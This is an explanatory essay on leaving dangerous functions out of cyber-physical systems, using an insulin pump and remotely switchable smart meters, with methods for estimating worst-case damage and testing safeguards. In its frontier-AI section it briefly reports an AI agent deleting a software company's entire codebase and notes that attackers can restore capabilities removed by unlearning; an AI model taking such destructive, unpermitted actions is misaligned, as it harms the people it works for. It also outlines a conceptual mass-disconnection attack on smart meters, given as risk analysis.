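# When to leave a dangerous function out of an autonomous or cyber-physical system

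## What dropping a function means and where it ranks among safety measures

An insulin pump is a wearable device that delivers insulin under the skin in amounts controlled by software. Its designers must decide whether it should accept dose commands by radio. A radio link lets the wearer dose from a handset without reaching under clothing, and lets a parent dose a small child from across the room. But a faulty handset, or a stranger with the right transmitter, could also trigger an overdose, which can kill. The designers can build the link and protect it, build it and restrict what it can do, or leave it out and have the wearer press buttons on the pump.

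The same choice comes up in any cyber-physical system, meaning one in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a car, a pump or a power grid. A function is something the system can do, such as braking, switching off a supply or accepting a remote command. Dropping or removing a function means not building it, or taking it out so that the system can no longer perform it.

Engineers use "hazard" in two ways. In the chemical industry, it means a physical or chemical property that can cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine, and *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) follows that usage. Engineers who study whole systems use it to mean a state of the system that can lead to harm, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) does. The second meaning suits software better, since a radio command has no harmful physical or chemical properties of its own.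 The pump's hazard is insulin flowing when the body does not need it, and the radio command is one of several functions that can cause it.

A function's damage potential is the worst credible harm it could cause if it acted wrongly or someone misused it, ignoring any safeguards. A safeguard is anything designers add to prevent or reduce harm from a function that stays in the system. It is independent if it still works after the function it guards fails or an attacker takes that function over. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all measures, and the tolerable failure rate is the highest frequency of a given harm that the responsible body accepts. Damage potential is unmanageable when it is too great to accept and nobody can show that any safeguard is good enough. Establishing that it is unmanageable requires separate tests.

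### Four responses to a dangerous function

If the designers drop the radio command, the pump has no way to receive a dose over the air. It may still have a radio that sends out dose records, as long as that radio accepts nothing back. They can instead limit the command by restricting its force, speed, reach, rate or conditions of use, so that the pump accepts only radio doses too small to do serious harm. They can add a safeguard, such as encryption that rejects unknown handsets. Or they can give the decision to a person by having the pump buzz, display the requested dose and wait for the wearer to press a button.

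These responses differ in how much harm remains possible if they fail. If the encryption breaks, or the wearer presses the button half asleep, the radio command can do as much harm as it could with no protection. A cap that holds limits the command to the harm possible within the cap. Dropping the function removes the harm it could cause, although the pump can still overdose its wearer through a jammed motor or a mistyped number.

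Dropping a function also differs from switching it off during operation. Many machines shut something down when they detect a fault, which Hendershot classes as "active" risk management. A dead man's switch disengages a lawn mower's blade when the operator lets go of the handle. A level switch closes the feed valve before a tank overflows. The blade and the full tank are still there, and protection depends on a sensor, some logic and a moving part all working when needed. A pump that disables its radio after three malformed commands likewise keeps the radio and depends on detection, so an attacker who sends well-formed commands never triggers the shutdown.

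Early car air bags fall on this boundary. They sometimes injured or killed small people in collisions that would not otherwise have seriously hurt them. One response was to let people disarm the bags. Hendershot counts this as eliminating the hazard, but under the definition used here it is switching off, because the bag is still in the car and an owner can rearm it. Manufacturers later built bags that inflate with less force, which is limiting.

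### From chemical plants to machine standards

Trevor Kletz, who worked on safety at the British chemical company ICI, first set out the idea of inherently safer design in 1978, in an article titled "What you don't have, can't leak". He proposed asking whether a plant needed a hazardous material at all, or needed so much of it, whereas the usual practice was to accept the plant's hazards and design systems to manage them.

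Engineers have since sorted the ways of doing this into four strategies: minimize, substitute, moderate and simplify. Hendershot gives the example of a European company that stored many tons of phosgene, a toxic gas, between the process that made it and the process that used it. The company then developed a process that makes phosgene on demand and feeds it straight in, with no storage. Another plant replaced pure ammonia with a 28 percent solution in water, which cut the distance a dangerous cloud could travel after a leak by a factor of up to 10. The phosgene company dropped a function, bulk storage, and kept its product, while the ammonia plant only limited a function.

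The translation to software is inexact because a chemical hazard lies in the substance and its conditions of use, whereas a dose command is only a message. The stock of phosgene probably corresponds to the message's authority, meaning how much insulin, current or motion it can release.

Hendershot ranks four kinds of safety measure by how reliable they usually are. Inherent measures, which remove or shrink the hazard, rank first. Passive measures, such as a vessel strong enough to hold a runaway reaction, rank second and work simply by existing. Active measures rank third, and procedural measures, which depend on people following rules, rank last.

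Machine builders follow a similar three-step order. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010) starts with inherently safe design, which changes the machine itself without using guards or protective devices. Safeguarding comes next, followed by information for use, such as warnings and manuals. This order is built into the definition of safeguarding, which is for hazards that designers "cannot reasonably" eliminate and for risks that safe design cannot reduce enough. The standard also assumes that a hazard left without protective measures will sooner or later cause harm, and it places the machine's safety ahead of its ability to perform its function, its usability and its cost. It covers only injury and damage to health, so it excludes harms such as the economic cost of a blackout.

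The four responses do not match these steps one to one. Limiting, for example, can be either a safeguard or part of a safe design. Under ISO 12100, a device that stops a machine from exceeding a set pressure is a safeguard, while a machine that cannot reach that pressure even without such a device is safe by design.

| Response | On the insulin pump | Hendershot's category | Step in ISO 12100 | What has to keep working |
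|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | No receiver for dose commands | Inherent | Safe design | Nothing |
| Limit | Radio doses capped at a size that does no serious harm | Inherent, or active if a separate device enforces the cap | Safe design or safeguarding | The cap |
| Add a safeguard | Encryption, overdose alarm | Passive or active | Safeguarding | Sensors, logic, keys, power |
| Give the decision to a person | Wearer confirms each dose | Mostly procedural | Safeguarding (the button) and information for use | The wearer's attention |

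### Why elimination ranks first

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a general guide to safety in standards. Protection inherent in a product's characteristics is likely to last, whereas even a well-designed guard can fail or be defeated, and users may ignore instructions. Leaving out a radio command, for example, removes the need to renew its encryption keys, detect its abuse or rely on users to keep the handset locked away.

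If a function acts wrongly *d* times a year and its safeguard misses a fraction *p* of those occasions, harm occurs *d* × *p* times a year. A safeguard reduces *p*, which someone has to estimate and then keep small for as long as the product is in use. Dropping the function sets *d* to zero, so *p* no longer matters. The formula also underestimates the harm from attackers, because it treats the safeguard's failures as random. An attacker searches for a case the safeguard misses and can then use it every time.

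Handing the decision to a person can also fail. Kroll and colleagues argue that people make poor backups for automation because someone who is not actively in control grows complacent and loses track of the situation. They discuss the Uber test car that struck and killed a person with a bicycle in 2018 while driving itself. The automated system had failed to recognize the victim, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Similarly, a wearer who has to approve each dose is poorly placed to catch a wrong one after approving a thousand correct ones.

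Hendershot describes a plant that applied the whole order of safety measures after an accident. Workers had moved chemical waste through a steam-heated pipe and left the pipe full, as procedures had prescribed for more than 20 years. It ruptured one weekend when the building was empty. Laboratory work traced the rupture to a previously unknown decomposition reaction that required water in the waste, a closed pipe and a failed steam-pressure controller at the same time. The company removed sources of water wherever it could, then added high-temperature cut-offs and larger pressure-relief devices, and told operators to clear the heated lines after each transfer. Where the water is gone, another steam-controller failure matters much less. The drawback was that waste streams the plant had been recycling now had to go to disposal. This is one incident, told by an advocate of the method, so it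 illustrates the ranking but is weak evidence for it.

Hendershot says the ranking holds "usually (but not always)", and a design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Refrigerator makers in the 1930s replaced toxic and flammable refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons, which were later found to damage the environment. An insulin pump without a radio command may lead some wearers to skip doses they cannot take discreetly, which is also harmful. Hendershot thinks too many engineers accept a hazard at the outset and go straight to controlling it. He advises asking first whether the hazard can be eliminated, then rechecking the whole system for hazards that the change has created.

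### The order in European law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, makes the order a legal duty. Under section 1.1.2 of its Annex III, manufacturers must eliminate hazards or reduce risks as far as possible through design, then protect against the remaining risks, and then inform users of the residual risks. The regulation applies to machines that reach the market from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*.

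Article 9 of the EU AI Act has the same structure for high-risk AI systems. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these requirements to most such systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the current consolidated text for the binding date.

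Both laws put elimination and reduction by design in a single step. Neither tells a manufacturer to prefer dropping a function to limiting it, and both stop at what is possible or feasible. (Outright bans on particular functions are a separate instrument.)

ISO 12100 is meant to supply the detail behind the Machinery Regulation, and its revision is late. The first draft failed at the European level and the second at both European and international levels, according to IBF Solutions' *ISO 12100 Revision* (2026). A third draft followed in the summer of 2026, and Certifico, an Italian compliance site, lists 15 September as the close of voting. Certifico also warns that the Regulation may start to apply without a general machine-safety standard to support it. For now, manufacturers have the 2010 edition, which does not cover all of the Regulation's requirements.

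Part of the dispute bears directly on dropping functions. The drafts introduce the term "tolerable risk", which the Regulation does not use. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* records that the European Trade Union Confederation objects and wants the standard to use the Regulation's term, "residual risk". France's labour ministry objects that a diagram in the draft would let manufacturers use tolerable risk to bypass the steps in section 1.1.2, and IBF Solutions reports that the third draft kept the diagram unchanged. The worry seems justified, because a designer who may stop at "tolerable" can add enough safeguards to a remote command to reach that level without ever considering whether the machine needs the command.

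The 2010 edition includes control systems under inherently safe design. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the second draft of the revision, moves the requirements for them to the chapter on safeguarding, alongside new clauses on remote control, remote software updates and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity measures in the third draft include encryption, multi-factor authentication, event logs and isolating the machine from networks. Isolation comes closest to leaving the remote function out, but most of the draft's guidance on remote commands falls under safeguarding, the second step.

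### Carrying the order over to AI

Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, have no blade or tank to remove, so it is not obvious what safe design means for them. Ziosi and colleagues order the available measures by whether they act on the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider world of users and regulators. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to not building the function. They cite emerging evidence that this can leave a model robustly ignorant of complex scientific subjects, though it does not work for simpler tendencies such as toxic language. "Unlearning", which tries to remove a capability from a model that already has it, suppresses the capability in most situations. However, attackers can bring it back through prompts or further training, so unlearning is more like a safeguard than a removal.

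*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the actions of AI systems as well as their knowledge. It describes techniques for limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence in systems that do safety-critical work. Sandboxing, for example, restricts how an AI agent can directly affect the world. The paper cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. An agent without permission to delete files could not have done that, even if it misread its instructions.

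Two of the 2026 papers conclude that AI developers neglect the design step. Kroll and colleagues write that AI research and development "under-attend this design-level approach to safety", and put most current effort into better components, filters and monitoring. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, examined safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Safety cases for frontier AI rely mostly on tests at release that found nothing wrong, and cover little about decisions during development. Aircraft engineers instead base their case on design decisions made throughout development, with testing as one part of it. Both papers draw on published work, so neither measures what developers do in private.

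Feakins and colleagues call eliminating hazards the first line of defence, but they consider it only briefly in their own worked example, a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They judge that the scale of the training data prevents developers from completely designing this knowledge out, and go on to training with human feedback and further guardrails. Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence on filtered training data that suggests elimination deserved more consideration.

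## Estimating the worst damage each function can do

Before deciding which functions to leave out, designers have to estimate how much harm each one could do. That harm often has little to do with the function's everyday purpose. For instance, utilities use remote off-switches in household electricity meters to deal with unpaid bills, but switching off enough meters at once could black out a country.

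In 2010 Britain planned to replace its 47 million meters with smart meters, which send readings and receive commands over a network. Energy companies could switch these meters off remotely. According to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the companies wanted the off switch so that they could move customers who did not pay onto prepayment tariffs without getting court orders.

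*Who controls the off switch?* (Anderson and Fuloria, 2010) describes a possible attack on smart electricity meters. An attacker takes over the head-end, the central computer that sends commands to the meters, and tells every meter to cut the supply. The attacker then changes the cryptographic keys that the meters use to recognise genuine commands, so the energy company cannot turn the supply back on. Electricians and householders have to bypass the meters by hand with jump leads. Millions of homes go without power for days and some for weeks, and people die from cold, from the failure of medical equipment, or from electrocution while working on live wires. The attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group or a criminal who wants a ransom. A bug in the meters' software could also cause widespread blackouts.

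Suppose a utility has 5 million such meters and an hour without electricity costs a household €10 (both figures are invented). If someone switches off every meter for 48 hours, the damage is 5,000,000 × 48 × €10, or €2.4 billion, before counting any deaths.

### From functions to outcomes

The estimate starts with a list of everything the system can do. The list has to include functions customers never see, such as software updates, key changes, maintenance ports and remote logins for suppliers' engineers. It should also include features the buyer has disabled. Wright and Lampe (2024) point out in *Cyber-Informed Engineering Notes Workbook* that an intruder who gains access can use features that authorised users cannot reach.

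For each function, the designers then ask what it could do if its controller were wrong or hostile. The controller is the program, person or organisation that decides when to use the function. A wrong controller might cut off a home because a payment record is out of date, while a hostile one could wait for the coldest night of the year to cut off everybody.

Next they estimate the harm. Deaths and injuries are best kept apart from money, since a single total needs a price for a life and then hides how many lives are in it. Finally, they record which functions can reach the same outcome. For the 5 million meters, the record might look like this:

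| Function | What a wrong or hostile controller could do with it | Could it black out all 5 million homes? | Could it stop the utility restoring power remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote off command | Open the switch in every meter | Yes | No |
| Remote power limit | Set the limit so low that the supply cuts out | Yes | No |
| Move to prepayment | Leave every home with no credit | Yes | No |
| Tariff change | Raise the price until prepaid credit runs out | Yes, if the homes are on prepayment | No |
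| Software update | Do any of the above, or disable the meter | Yes | Yes |
| Supplier's remote login to the head-end | Send any of the other remote commands | Yes | Yes |
| Key change | Lock the utility out of its own meters | No | Yes |
| Technician's port on the meter | Cut off one home per visit | No | No |
| Remote reading | Reveal when people are at home | No | No |

Six of the nine functions can cause the same blackout. Anderson and Fuloria noticed that a very high tariff would work like an off command, because it would soon exhaust a customer's credit. Deleting only the off command would therefore remove very little of the danger. All six functions rely on the physical switch inside the meter. Without that switch, a malicious update could still wreck the billing system, but homes would keep their electricity.

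### Imagining an adversary

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, propose one way to fill in such a table for systems with an AI component. The analyst first chooses "targets", the things that the AI's output can affect. In a chemical plant these include the electrical signal leaving the controller, the valve it moves, the flow through the valve and the reaction downstream. They recommend choosing targets at very different scales, because each reveals consequences that the others do not.

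For each target, the analyst estimates the "single component maximum possible damage", the harm from a worst-case malfunction of the AI component in isolation. The true worst case would be unimaginably unlikely or require a superhuman AI, so the analyst instead imagines a human adversary who has taken control of the component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. The estimate includes financial loss, harm to people and any other kind of harm.

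In one of their worked examples, they estimate the worst damage from the movement of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, at $200, since an adversary could knock over furniture or drive the robot down the stairs. In another, they estimate the worst damage from giving HAL 9000, the fictional spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, control of life support at $10 billion plus four lives. The estimate does not depend on how clever the software is. Welding robots have simple control systems but still need several layers of protection because they can do so much harm.

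Most failures will do far less damage than the estimate. Williams and Yampolskiy went through the 92 incidents then in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found some degree of malicious intent in only 8. They therefore treat the estimate as a cap, but it can be too low. In a footnote, they report that a robot vacuum got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free, which was more harm than they had thought possible from such a robot. An analyst who imagines a malicious person steering the robot around the furniture could easily miss this kind of accident.

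The method's main gap is that it estimates damage "in isolation". Suppose the 5 million homes are drawing half a kilowatt each, or 2.5 gigawatts in total. If that demand disappears within seconds, power stations are producing too much, the grid's frequency rises, and generators may disconnect to avoid damage. Homes with unaffected meters could then lose power too. Williams and Yampolskiy separately score how tightly the component is connected to others and how complex the interactions are, but that score does not change the damage figure.

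### Starting from the consequences

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, instead start with the harm and then look for the functions that could cause it. They call this consequence-focused design. It is the first principle of Cyber-Informed Engineering, their approach that aims to remove opportunities for cyberattacks while a system is still being designed.

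In Wright and Lampe's version, the team first writes down what the organisation is for, which of its functions are critical, and how the new system supports them. It then lists "high-consequence events", worst first, such as disruptions that would endanger people, destroy equipment or ruin the organisation financially. At this stage the team does not need to ask how likely an event is, or whether an attack could cause it. Leaving those questions until later prevents people from dismissing a disaster because they cannot think of how it would happen.

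The team looks for causes only after this step. Wright and Sachs (2023), in *Engineering-In Cybersecurity*, name three ways digital technology can set off a high-consequence event: an unauthorised action, invalid data that drives an automatic action, and interference with a digital control. For the meters, the first could be a forged "off" command. The second could be a corrupted billing file that makes the head-end disconnect a million customers who have paid. The third could be a blocked "on" command, which would leave homes dark after a legitimate power cut. Someone who pictures only an intruder sending "off" commands would probably miss the last two.

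*Cyber Informed Engineering (CIE) Principles Slide Presentation* (Lampe and Wright, 2024) uses six measures of impact to compare events: area impacted, attack breadth, cost, duration, system integrity and safety. These cover more than financial loss, but the presentation gives no scales for them, so two teams could rank the same events differently.

Starting from the organisation's mission also has a drawback, because the team sees most clearly the harms that hurt the organisation. A utility exists to deliver electricity, so it will list a blackout at once, but it may be slower to list the burglar who uses half-hourly readings to find empty houses. At this step the team can also miss functions that support nothing critical, and the laboratory has a separate principle, design simplification, for finding those. Another principle, on interdependencies, would probably catch the 2.5 gigawatts,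 since it covers the other systems that depend on this one's outputs.

### Searching for unsafe control actions

Both of these methods rely on somebody thinking of the right disaster. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, makes the search more systematic by going through a system's commands one at a time. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps:

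1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, draw a boundary around the system, and list the hazards that could lead to those losses. The boundary encloses what the designers can influence. A roofing company can put fences on the roof it is repairing, but not on the house next door.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running in one direction and feedback in the other.
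3. For each command, they ask when giving it, failing to give it or giving it at the wrong time would lead to a hazard. Each such case is an "unsafe control action".
4. They look for ways in which each unsafe action could come about, such as missing feedback or a controller's mistaken picture of the situation, and turn the results into safety requirements.

The record of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the command, the type of error, the context and the hazard. For the meters, one entry might read: "The head-end (controller) sends (type) the off command (command) to homes that depend on electric heating during a frost (context), which leaves people without heat (hazard)." The context matters because few commands are dangerous at all times. For example, Rismani and colleagues studied an algorithm under development in Canada that chooses insulin doses without a person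 in the loop. A dose that is right after a meal could be dangerous before one.

The on command also has a hazard that is easy to overlook. Suppose a customer pays an overdue bill, and the head-end restores the supply while an electrician who assumed the power was off is working on the wires. The electrician may die even though every part of the system worked as designed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses STPA partly because older methods such as fault trees trace accidents back to broken parts, so they miss hazards that come from the way working parts interact.

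STPA does not estimate how much damage an unsafe action would do, so it does not rank cutting off 5 million homes in a frost above cutting off one. It also covers only the commands in the diagram, so it will miss a maintenance login that everyone has forgotten. As Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, different analysts would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards, although the written record at least lets others check their judgement. It therefore seems best to use STPA to find the dangerous functions and one of the other two methods to judge how bad each could be.

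### What makes the damage large

When harm builds up over time, a rough formula for the damage is

D = N × c × T

where N is the number of units affected, c is the harm per unit per hour, and T is the number of hours until things are back to normal. For one meter, D is 1 × €10 × 48, or €480. The other factor of 5 million comes entirely from the fact that one command can reach every meter.

Ordinary faults are easier to handle because they are spread out over time. If each meter fails once in 50 years and stays off for 48 hours, the utility will have 100,000 failures a year, costing €48 million. Repair crews can handle that many, which is about 270 a day. A mass switch-off would cause 50 years' worth of failures in two days. Shared updates create the same problem. Anderson and Fuloria note that when an update disables 100 internet routers, technicians can fix them in a few hours, but the same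 mistake in 8 million electricity meters would be catastrophic. So a test showing that one unit is safe enough is little evidence that a fleet is safe when all its units take the same commands.

The harm per hour, c, depends largely on how much energy the function can release or withhold. Williams and Yampolskiy sort systems into low energy (household appliances and computers), medium (transport, mines and small factories) and high (nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants). They combine this with how well people understand the technology to predict how bad an accident could be and how far away its victims could be. A household meter built on familiar technology would get their lowest rating, with harm that reaches no further than its users. That is reasonable for one meter but badly wrong for 5 million. Their rating doesn't account for the number of units, so the analyst has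 to remember to treat the whole fleet as a target.

The time until someone can stop the function affects both N and T. If a bad update goes out to all 5 million meters within a minute, nobody can react before it finishes. If it goes out evenly over a week and someone notices after a day, it has reached about 700,000 meters. Williams and Yampolskiy judge the chance of a timely intervention by how quickly the output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how often a person checks it, and how easily an operator could correct the problem.

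Damage is also larger when nobody can undo it. Suppose the attacker changes the keys as well, so that somebody has to visit every home. If 5,000 electricians each restore 20 homes a day, the work takes 50 days, and the average home waits 25 days, or 600 hours. The damage is then 5,000,000 × 600 × €10, or €30 billion. That is about twelve times the €2.4 billion for the off command alone, when the utility can still send the on command, even though changing the keys cuts nobody off by itself. The €10 would probably not hold for that long, since some people would move out, some businesses would fail, and many householders would bypass their own meters and risk electrocution, but the damage would clearly still be larger. The formula cannot be extended to cover the people who have died by then.

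### Which worst cases are credible

An analyst can always make the worst case worse by assuming one more failure. Williams and Yampolskiy acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with a component that controls the cooling of a nuclear plant. One analyst says the worst outcome is a day's lost production, because the backup cooling will prevent lasting damage. Another says the backup might fail too, which would destroy the core, but the containment building would protect everyone outside. A third says the containment might also fail, harming millions. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore treat any worst-case figure as a rough estimate of the scale of power involved.

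Much of this disagreement disappears once the analysts agree on whether to count safeguards. Damage potential is the worst credible harm before counting safeguards such as the backup cooling and the containment building, so the third analyst is right under this definition. The first two may also be right that the plant is safe, but that depends on how well the safeguards work, which needs its own evidence.

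The three methods limit what counts as "credible" in different ways. Williams and Yampolskiy assume a human adversary, so the estimate is limited to what a capable person could do with the component. In consequence-focused design, the team may first list any event, but it must then explain how an attack or a failure could cause it. In STPA, a hazard is a state that leads to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions, such as a frost. The system boundary limits the analysis to states that the designers can do something about.

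The mass switch-off passes all of these tests. Each step uses a function that is already in the table, and frosts are common. Long urban blackouts have happened before. Anderson and Fuloria describe a six-week failure in central Auckland, during which about 60,000 of the district's 74,000 employees had to work from home or from other premises. People have also tried to cause such blackouts, as in 1996, when the IRA planned to blow up transformers at substations that supply London. A designer can reasonably leave out a scenario in which the blackout starts a war, because that depends on government decisions that the meters do not control.

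Even with these limits, two careful analysts could disagree about whether an attacker would manage to take over both the head-end and the keys. Writing down both figures, with the assumption that separates them, is usually better than arguing about which one is the worst case. Analysts can also err by imagining too little, as the robot vacuum case shows.

### What governments decided about the off-switch

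Governments and utilities have disagreed about whether smart meters should have a remote off switch. By 2010 the Italian utility ENEL had installed over 30 million smart meters, and according to Anderson and Fuloria it saved a great deal of money by remotely moving defaulters to prepayment. The Flemish energy regulator, VREG, marked "yes" for remote on/off control or power limitation in a list of smart-meter functions. The Netherlands first required the switch and then reversed that decision.

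Dutch grid operators began a small-scale rollout of smart meters in January 2012 and had fitted them at almost 600,000 addresses by the end of 2013. The rules then required the meters to have a switch that could remotely stop, restart or limit the electricity supply. During the rollout, people raised doubts about the switch's safety and usefulness, and the government reviewed it with grid operators, suppliers, consumer groups and scientists.

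Officials explained their reasoning in the explanatory note to a draft decree, which the Raad van State (2014), the Dutch government's advisory council on legislation, reviewed that summer. The grid operators had already taken precautions against a mass switch-off, such as using special security keys and making sure that nobody could switch off a group of meters at once. The officials still considered what would happen if attackers got past these measures. They concluded that crews might have to restore the supply by hand, one household at a time, and that the effect on society could be considerable. This is close to the reasoning behind the €30 billion figure, although the note includes no cost estimate.

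The economics minister, H.G.J. Kamp, announced the decision in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2014), a letter to the Dutch senate. His main reason was that the switch's added value was too uncertain to outweigh its costs and possible security risks. He also feared that an incident or bad publicity would lead people to refuse smart meters altogether. A month later, in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2014), a set of written answers to parliament, he said the meters' security was in order. So the Dutch dropped the requirement even though they considered the meters well protected. Doubts about the benefits carried at least as much weight in the decision as the damage estimate.

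The decree removed the switch from the list of compulsory features but still allowed new meters to have one. According to the public consultation report, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Verslag Internetconsultatie AMvB Grootschalige uitrol slimme meter* (2014), the suppliers' association Energie-Nederland complained that this was inconsistent, because a switch too risky to require was presumably too risky to allow.

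Kamp wrote that the new meter model grid operators would install from January 2015 would have no switch. The operators agreed to use a software change to permanently disable the switch in meters already in people's homes. For meters that could not take the change, they would periodically repeat a risk analysis.

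## Testing whether that damage can be managed

A damage estimate ignores safeguards, so a frightening figure does not settle what to do about a function. Airliners and nuclear reactors could kill a great many people, and societies accept them because engineers have kept such accidents rare. Four questions help to find out whether the designers of a dangerous function can do the same:

1. Can someone detect the harm and stop it in time? If not, all the protection has to work before the command goes out.
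2. Is there an independent safeguard? If not, one fault or one intrusion can cause the full damage.
3. Can anyone show that the failure rate is low enough? If not, the function may still be safe, but nobody has good grounds for relying on it.
4. Do failures come at random, rather than at a moment an adversary chooses? If not, a quiet past is poor evidence of a quiet future.

One "no" is usually a reason to redesign. Designers can add a missing safeguard, or slow a command down so that staff have time to cancel it. The case for dropping the function becomes strong when the damage is too great to accept, nobody can show that the function will never misfire, and a misfire couldn't be stopped because nobody could react in time or the safeguard would fail along with the function. If no redesign changes this, including one that caps the harm, the damage potential is unmanageable.

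### Stopping the harm in time

To stop harm, a system needs a warning, enough time to act on it, and a safe state to move to. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had several seconds of warning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that radar detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact and classified them as a vehicle. The software then kept changing the label between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never determined where the victim was heading.

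A safe state can also be hard to find. A train can usually just stop, but a robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. The paper also describes a robotaxi that braked hard but struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian. It then pulled over to the side of the road, which is normally the cautious thing to do, and dragged the person underneath it.

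For the 5 million meters, the safe state is "supply on", at least for most homes. But nobody has time to react to a command that reaches every meter within a minute.

An automatic monitor could react faster than people. Furrer (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that every deployed system contains hidden vulnerabilities, however careful its developers, and that a run-time monitor should therefore be the last defence. The monitor is extra hardware and software that watches the system while it runs. One part compares sensor readings, outputs and internal values with fixed rules, such as the permitted range of an output. Another uses machine learning to model normal behaviour and looks for departures from it. The monitor has to distinguish rare but possible readings from those that should never occur. When it finds one of the latter, it can block a command, override a value, cut off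 part of the network or force the system into a safe state.

A monitor that blocks abnormal commands is the best alternative to removing a function that people badly need. If a utility normally disconnects a few hundred homes a day through smart meters, the monitor could block the head-end as soon as it tried to disconnect ten thousand.

Furrer acknowledges that intervention is the riskiest phase, because a machine's decision then directly affects the physical world. The monitor also makes the system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail and new openings for attackers. If the monitor uses AI, the AI may malfunction or take actions that nobody can explain. Data on serious accidents are scarce, so developers often have to train the monitor on simulated ones. Furrer gives two examples, collision avoidance for ships and intrusion detection on a military data network, but no failure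 rate for either.

A learned monitor may also miss what its designers failed to foresee. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that such systems learn only the features that their training required. If something new differs from the training examples in a feature the system never learned, it looks familiar to the system. Engineers can test the monitor on novelties they know about, but they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble those it will encounter.

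### Whether the safeguard is independent

Bloomfield and Rushby also favour run-time monitors, which they call guards, but their main concern is which components the guard is built from. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. Neither relies on the AI, so both can still work when the AI fails.

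A self-driving car is harder to guard. Ordinary software can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything, but it needs the positions of other cars and pedestrians. If those come from the same AI perception system that the car uses to drive, the check will overlook any pedestrian the car has missed. Giving the guard its own simpler sensors restores some independence, but the guard then tends to brake late, abruptly and sometimes for no reason.

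Nuclear plants combine a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that intervenes if the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a separate shutdown system that stops the reactor if the plant drifts further. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that only the shutdown system has to guarantee safety. The other two reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

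Independence between a function and its safeguard is valuable because it lets engineers multiply their failure rates. Suppose a harm may happen at most once in a billion hours. A function that misfires once in 100,000 hours meets that target if its safeguard misses only one misfire in 10,000, and both of those numbers are small enough for engineers to check by testing. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguard's misses are unrelated to the function's misfires.

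It is doubtful that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of the same program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent failures would explain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses one explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

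Testing cannot show that a controller and its safeguard fail independently at the rates that matter. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If two actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and the testers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. The argument for independence therefore has to come from the design. For instance, a mechanical relief valve shares no software with the controller whose errors it corrects.

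Attackers make independence even harder to achieve because they can also target the safeguard. A rule in the head-end that forbids mass disconnections is useless once an attacker controls the head-end. If the rule is in each meter's software, it still works after that attack, but the attacker can use the head-end to send a malicious update that removes it. The safeguard is independent only if nothing sent over the network can change it.

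### How much testing it takes

Suppose a function fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it gets through a very short time *dt* without failing is 1 − λ*dt*. Multiplying these chances together over T hours gives the chance of no failure at all:

P(no failure in T hours) = exp(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, testers need to run the system for long enough that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving. Setting exp(−λT) to 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The testing time is therefore

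T ≈ 3/λ

provided nothing fails. If there is one failure, it rises to about 4.7/λ.

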